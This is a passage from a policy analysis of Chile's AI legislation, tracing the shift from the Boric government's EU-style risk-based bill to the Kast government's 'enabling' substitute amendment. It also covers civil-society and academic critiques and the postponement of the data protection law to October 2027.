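It is also unclear whether the EU Act's list would cover a score used to decide whom to visit first. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. If it did cover the score, the service would have to assess the score's impact on fundamental rights before using it, register its use and tell families that officials were using it to help make decisions about them.

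### Derechos Digitales and the European model

Before the bill existed, Derechos Digitales set out some relevant criteria in *Contribución conjunta sobre derechos humanos en el entorno digital en Chile*, a 2023 submission with APC to the UN's periodic review of Chile's human rights record. One of its complaints concerned two tools from the pandemic, a symptom-checking app and a police website for travel permits. Derechos Digitales and two other organisations had found through information requests that the state launched both without analysing their impact on human rights or first assessing whether they were necessary, reasonable and lawful. The AI bill would not have required that analysis, though the comparison is this report's, not Derechos Digitales'.

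The recommendations that followed, APC's *Recomendaciones para Chile sobre derechos humanos en entornos digitales* (2024), did not deal with AI but did ask Chile for an independent data protection authority, which it has since created.

Derechos Digitales addressed the European model more directly in March 2026, in a reply to the Inter-American rapporteur on freedom of expression. Mantilla and Camacho (2026), in *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, describe two phases of AI policy in Latin America. Until mid-2023, governments wrote strategies and ethical frameworks. Since then, there has been a wave of bills meant to "replicate" Europe's regulation.

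They doubt that this will work against the largest American technology companies. Their main evidence comes from data protection, where Brazil and Colombia both have laws modelled on Europe's. In 2024 Brazil's authority suspended a new Meta privacy policy that allowed the company to use people's data for AI, and lifted the suspension after Meta promised users a way to refuse. Colombian users got no such option. Mantilla and Camacho think Brazil's larger market explains the difference.

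This is a serious problem for Chile, which has a smaller population than Brazil or Colombia and proposed much lower fines than the EU. But Meta may have been responding to enforcement as much as to the number of users. Brazil's authority had ordered it to stop, and Mantilla and Camacho do not describe a similar order in Colombia.

They also warn that company lobbying can weaken rights protections while a bill is in Congress. They report that Brazilian legislators, under pressure from technology companies, made compulsory assessments of AI's impact on rights optional. The Chilean government left such assessments out of its bill from the start.

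Mantilla and Camacho find that no country in the region has an adequate law on the state's use of AI. For Chile, they cite a 2024 resolution from the Council for Transparency recommending that public bodies publish details of their automated systems, including any assessment of their impact on human rights. The resolution is not binding, and the council has not monitored whether anyone follows it.

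Their answers on AI legislation cover the region as a whole, with Brazil as the main example. The answers do not analyse the Chilean bill's articles or call on Congress to pass or reject it, so they are weak evidence of the organisation's position on the bill.

### The government's case and the opposite criticism

In the message that introduced the bill, the government defended the European approach as proportionate because some uses of AI threaten rights more than others and should face stricter rules. As in the 2020 draft policy, it wanted rules flexible enough for a fast-changing technology, so it preferred "broad and simple" standards and left the details to regulations. It also wanted industry and users to play a leading part in managing risk. It chose the data protection authority as the regulator because AI systems depend on data.

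Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), three scholars from the Universidad Católica, think even this is the wrong kind of law. In *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, they compare it to a "framework law" for electricity or mathematics. They argue that a chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They would amend the laws for each sector and leave enforcement to the regulators that already know that sector.

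They would also abolish the risk categories and the fines attached to them. They argue that general-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to classify their risk in advance, and that the European system makes innovators bear the burden of that uncertainty before they reach the market. They also cite a concern raised in an expert consultation, that companies without the money to comply with the Chilean bill may not declare that they use AI. The science ministry responds to the wider criticism that the bill requires no prior authorisation, only compliance that the state can check afterwards.

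Amunátegui and colleagues propose replacing risk categories with general technical standards for building AI. The law would presume that a company certified under a recognised standard had taken due care. Courts would then decide who should pay when a system caused harm. This would suit cases with an identifiable victim and a measurable loss, such as a crash involving a self-driving car.

It would work less well for many of the harms that worry Derechos Digitales. The three scholars acknowledge that digital technologies can do a little damage to many people, and that often nobody has standing to sue or a loss large enough to justify suing. Families who do not know that a public service has scored their children are in a similar position.

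However, they want stricter rules for the state than the government proposed, because the state is harder to hold responsible than a company. They would require public bodies to record which AI systems they use and to obtain an audit before spending money on a new one. Anyone could then request the audit report under transparency rules. Under the 2024 bill, the service that scores children could start work without an audit.

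## From the Chamber to the substitute text, 2025 to December 2026

By December 2025, the Chamber of Deputies had approved a much shorter version of the AI bill and sent it to the Senate. A new government took office in March 2026 and decided to replace the text. It filed its substitute amendment on 4 December 2026, but the bill does not change until Congress approves the amendment.

### What the Chamber changed

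The Chamber's science committee heard more than 35 people and organisations in 2023 and 2024. Amunátegui and colleagues list the main complaints. Amazon, which sells AI services, thought the bill defined unacceptable and high risk too broadly. The Council for Transparency warned that parts of the bill might overlap with or contradict existing laws. Critics also objected that the bill used European terms with no counterpart in Chilean law.

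The Boric government amended its own bill five times. The text shrank from more than 30 permanent articles to 18, but it kept the penalties and the classification of uses by risk. When the bill reached a Senate committee vote in November 2026, the Senate still described the EU AI Act as the bill's inspiration. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026), the bill had four levels of risk, fines of up to 20,000 UTM and stricter duties for AI in education, employment, health and public order.

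The bill still banned social scoring, harmful manipulation of behaviour and real-time remote biometric recognition in public places. The Senate said the ban on biometric recognition had only narrow exceptions. The 2024 exception for the police was wide, so either the Chamber narrowed it or the Senate's description understates how wide it is.

CNN Chile also reported that the bill would apply to Chilean companies and to foreign ones domiciled in Chile. If that is accurate, it is a large concession, because the 2024 text also covered providers with no base in Chile if people used their systems' output there.

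The copyright exception for AI training was dropped. SCD, the society that represents Chilean musicians, said in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *SCD sobre el nuevo artículo que modifica la ley de propiedad intelectual* (2026) that the exception was first narrowed to non-profit research and that the committee then rejected it unanimously. SCD is an interested party, and by May 2026 it was campaigning against a new article that it said would let any AI tool use protected works without permission.

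### Lincolao's case for a different model

José Antonio Kast, a right-wing politician, succeeded President Gabriel Boric. Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, attended a UN forum on AI governance in Geneva in early July, with representatives of more than 100 countries. At the end of August, she announced that the government would replace the whole text of the AI bill within days.

Lincolao called Boric's bill "incongruous", according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She objected that it followed European legislation, which focuses on preventing risks and banning uses. She looked instead to the United States and Singapore, whose policies she thought did more to encourage investment and innovation.

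Lincolao developed the argument in October. She said in Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), "We want to enable development, creation, testing and experimentation" at every level, and added that a country that only observes is a passenger. Cooperativa described the text she was preparing as more flexible and without risk categories.

Lincolao also called the choice between innovation and safety a "false dilemma". López (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao*, reported that she wanted the debate to leave fear behind and treat AI as an opportunity, with training at the centre. She proposed training workers to address AI's possible effect on jobs and especially emphasised self-teaching, saying, "There's YouTube, there are classes."

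Amunátegui and colleagues had already made a more detailed case against copying Europe. They pointed out that Chile's AI industry is small and has fewer resources to adapt to new rules. The EU also had strong data protection and cybersecurity rules to build on, while Chile was still putting its own in place. They concluded that the bill would create uncertainty and discourage local investment without effectively protecting fundamental rights.

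This is a reasonable argument for simpler rules, but Lincolao's two examples support it only in part. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, so its government has ways to influence them that Chile lacks. It also has some binding rules, such as the law on large AI developers that California passed in 2025. Singapore is a better comparison because it is a small country that mostly uses other countries' models. It has relied largely on voluntary guidance for AI, but it has had a working data protection commission for more than a decade, while Chile's equivalent has not yet opened.

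The "false dilemma" argument could also support the bill Lincolao wanted to replace, because if safety and innovation do not conflict, safety rules need not hold innovation back. Training can help people whose jobs AI has changed, but it does little for people who are wrongly refused a loan or a benefit by an AI system.

### The experts' warning

Within a week of her announcement, experts warned that the difficulty would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*).

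The warning matters because the 2024 bill, which left out the EU's pre-sale checks, had little bureaucracy to cut. Most of the burden came from the seven requirements for high-risk systems. The government could simplify some of these for small companies with little effect on anyone's rights. But regulators and people harmed by a system would rely on the records that companies have to keep to find out what went wrong.

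In *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) objected to treating the debate as a contest between people who want to speed up AI and people who want to restrict it. He wanted governance that would protect people and let Chile develop its own AI capabilities. He warned in the column's title of the risk of regulating too late, and the government's delays increased that risk.

### A vote without the promised text

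By early November, more than two months after Lincolao's announcement, the government still had not filed the amendment, partly because of internal disagreement. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and Segpres, the ministry that manages the government's bills in Congress.

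One dispute was over Lincolao's proposal to give technology companies 100 per cent accelerated depreciation. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits over several years, but her proposal would presumably have let a technology company deduct the full cost of its servers at once. The state would then have collected less tax at first and more later, and officials objected to the effect on public finances.

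The Senate's Future Challenges committee had been waiting for the amendment, but when it did not arrive, the committee unanimously approved the bill in general. Rojo Edwards chaired the committee, and its other members were Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz Coke and Manuel José Ossandón. Their vote left the bill ready for the full Senate, and they provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

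The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the committee supported the European model. The senators approved the bill only in general and knew that the government planned to replace the text, so a senator who wanted strict rules and one who wanted hardly any could both have voted yes.

### What the substitute does

The government met the deadline. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe the amendment as an "enabling" framework law that lets people and companies develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It focuses strongly on the state and leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws. Lincolao said it "enshrines the freedom to innovate". The government left two of the most contested subjects, the use of copyrighted works and tax incentives, for later debate.

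| | Bill before the Senate committee | Substitute amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | More duties for more dangerous uses | Enabling framework law |
| Prior authorisation | Not required, according to the Boric government | Not required |
| Risk levels | Four | Lincolao's October plan had none; final text unconfirmed |
| Bans | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, real-time biometric recognition | Unconfirmed |
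| Sanctions | Fines of up to 20,000 UTM | Left to sectoral and general laws |
| Copyrighted works | Exception removed | Left for debate |

The promise of no prior authorisation changes less than it might seem to, because companies did not need a permit under the 2024 bill either. The bans and the seven requirements matter more. A law can let companies launch products without permission and still forbid them to score people by their social behaviour. In their opening summary, Olmos and Rivera mention neither the risk levels nor the bans. Lincolao's October plan suggests that the risk levels have been dropped, but the bans could remain as a separate list.

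Leaving sanctions to other laws is the clearest break with the 2024 bill. It resembles the sector-by-sector enforcement that Amunátegui and colleagues proposed. Part of this enforcement could come from laws Chile has already passed on computer crime (2022), financial technology (2023), and cybersecurity and data protection (both 2024). By the end of 2025, Congress was also considering a bill on realistic AI imitations of people's faces, bodies and voices.

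Each of these laws covers only part of the problem. For example, a shopping centre might scan visitors' faces and compare them with a list of suspected shoplifters. The bill before the committee would probably have banned this and allowed a fine. If the substitute contains no such ban, visitors would have to rely mainly on the data protection law, which regulates how companies handle biometric data. They would also need an authority that could enforce it.

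The Senate may also have to decide how much of the text the government can replace. The government submitted the amendment in the second chamber, where the rule that amendments must relate to a bill's core ideas is hardest to apply. The 2024 bill aimed both to promote AI and to protect people's fundamental rights. The substitute clearly promotes AI, so an objection would probably be about whether it still protects those rights.

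### The data protection law is postponed

Law 21.719, the data protection reform, was due to take effect at the start of December 2026, but the government asked Congress to postpone it until December 2027. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explains that companies and public bodies needed more time to adapt, and the Agency needed time to issue rules. The proposal left the law's duties unchanged but enlarged the Agency's board from three members to five. The president would appoint the members with the approval of two thirds of serving senators.

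The Senate's Constitution Committee approved the idea unanimously in October, but its chair, Pedro Araya, said senators still had to decide how long the delay should be. Former senator Felipe Harboe suggested applying the law in stages and keeping its main rules in force.

Congress settled on a shorter delay. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026) reported the new date while the proposal was still in the Senate, and 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) specifies 15 October 2027. One reason for the delay was that the government had not yet set up the Agency. The Chamber's approval left the proposal ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). The final version provides for appointing the board early, and the government expects the Agency to set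 out before October how it will apply the law.

A column in El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense if the government uses them to name the board, set up the Agency and publish guidance on time. The early appointments should help, but two thirds of the Senate must agree on the members, which could take a while.

The delay affects AI regulation under either text. If Congress returned to the 2024 design, it would rely on an enforcement agency with no experience. The substitute would rely on general laws for the sanctions it lacks, and one of the main ones, the new version of the data protection law, will not apply until October 2027. Until then, Chile has its older data protection law, which has no dedicated authority to enforce it.

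### The substitute and Derechos Digitales' requests

Writing for Derechos Digitales in March 2026, Mantilla and Camacho criticised European-style bills but did not ask for weaker rules. Lincolao had not yet announced the substitute, so they were not responding to it. The comparison below is this report's own, based on requests that Derechos Digitales made before the substitute existed.

"Enabling" means different things in the two positions. In 2021 Derechos Digitales wanted legal rules to count as an enabling factor because they set binding limits, while Lincolao's law is enabling because it lets people use AI without asking permission first. The two meanings are compatible if the law also sets firm limits on what people may do. Without the bans or something like them, the substitute would be much further from the 2021 request than Boric's bill was.

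The substitute's focus on the state could bring it closer to what Derechos Digitales wanted, since the organisation had criticised the lack of adequate rules on the state's use of AI. If the substitute makes public bodies disclose their AI systems and assess them before use, it would fill a gap in the 2024 bill. But if it mainly encourages ministries to adopt AI, it would repeat the optimism that the organisation criticised in the first draft policy. A service that scores children, for example, might then get help to build its system without having to show that the system works.

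Leaving sanctions to other laws also makes the postponement worse by the standards of Derechos Digitales, which campaigned for the data protection reform. The new law requires an impact assessment when data processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. This assessment is narrower than a human rights assessment of an AI system, but it could cover many of the same systems, including one that profiles families.

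The hearings in the Chamber dealt with a risk-based bill. If the Senate adopts the substitute, the deputies will have to accept or reject a model that their committee did not examine in those hearings. The Senate committee can still invite experts and civil society to comment before it votes article by article. That would let them question the structure of the law itself, which Derechos Digitales said the 2021 consultation had not allowed them to do.
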